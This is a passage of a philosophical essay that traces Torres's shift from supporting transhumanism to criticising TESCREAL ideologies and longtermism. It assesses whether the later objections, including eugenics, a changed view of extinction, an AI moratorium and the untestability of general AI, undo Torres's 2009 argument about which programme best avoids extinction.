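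As late as 2016, Torres hoped that a greater mind would rescue humanity, but later rejected that idea too. The investor Jaan Tallinn had said that if we get AI right, all the other risks become much more manageable. Torres called this an almost literal *deus ex machina*, the god who arrives by stage machinery to save a play's characters.

In 2023 Torres widened the criticism to a group of ideologies under the acronym TESCREAL, which stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism (Torres and Sirius, 2023, *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*). In a Current Affairs interview, *Why Effective Altruism and “Longtermism” Are Toxic Ideologies* (2023), Torres discusses the danger that such plans for improving the world will make it much worse.

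In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and Torres traced these movements to twentieth-century eugenics, which aimed to improve the human stock by controlling who had children. They argued that the same ideals now drive companies to build artificial general intelligence, a system meant to do almost anything a human mind can do. They also argued that engineers can test a system against a defined purpose but cannot properly test the safety of one that is supposed to do everything. Gebru and Torres recommended building tools for specific tasks instead.

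Torres's view of extinction itself changed. In the 2023 history of human extinction, Torres distinguishes the process of going extinct from the condition of being extinct, and leans towards the view that extinction is bad only because of what people suffer and lose as it happens. In work from 2025, Torres opposes the wish to see posthumans take our place, calling it "Silicon Valley pro-extinctionism". In the 2009 paper, Torres had mentioned without alarm that technology might let us build posthumans "to take our place on the phylogenetic tree".

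### Whether the later reasons answer the argument

Much of the case against longtermism does not apply to the 2009 argument, which is addressed to anyone who wants to avoid self-annihilation. A person can want this for the sake of people alive now, without counting 10¹⁴ future lives or accepting a duty to colonise space. If transhumanism were the least dangerous course, someone indifferent to humanity's cosmic potential would still have a reason to choose it.

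The link with eugenics doesn't settle which programme is safest either, because an idea with a shameful history can still be right about a risk. But the history is relevant if it shows how people would use enhancement, for instance to decide whose children should be born. Torres ruled out primitivism on moral grounds in 2009, and can reject transhumanism on moral grounds too. That would leave broad relinquishment and steady-as-she-goes, and the choice between them would depend on their risks.

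The change of mind about extinction has a larger effect, because it alters what the programmes are supposed to achieve. Suppose that one programme carries a 5 per cent risk of killing everyone and a 20 per cent risk of killing half of humanity, while another carries risks of 6 and 5 per cent respectively. The 2009 argument favours the first, which has the lower risk of annihilation. But if extinction is bad only because it harms the people it kills, a better guide is the expected share of humanity killed, which is 15 per cent under the first programme and 8.5 per cent under the second. A programme that ends with only posthumans alive would also now count as a failure, though it would have counted as a success in 2009. These may be good reasons to stop asking the question Torres asked in 2009, but they do not show that the earlier answer was wrong.

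Torres's support for a moratorium on AI contradicts the earlier answer that giving up a whole field is implausible. The best defence of the new view is that the chips and data centres behind the most advanced AI are hard to hide. Equipment for altering genes is smaller and cheaper, so this defence supports a moratorium on AI but not one on biotechnology.

The engineering argument from 2024 most undermines the protective conclusion. If we need greater minds to handle dangers we cannot conceive of, we also cannot check whether such a mind is handling them well or has become one of them. The argument has less force against modest enhancements such as a memory drug, which researchers can test in an ordinary trial, but these are also the enhancements least likely to prevent extinction.
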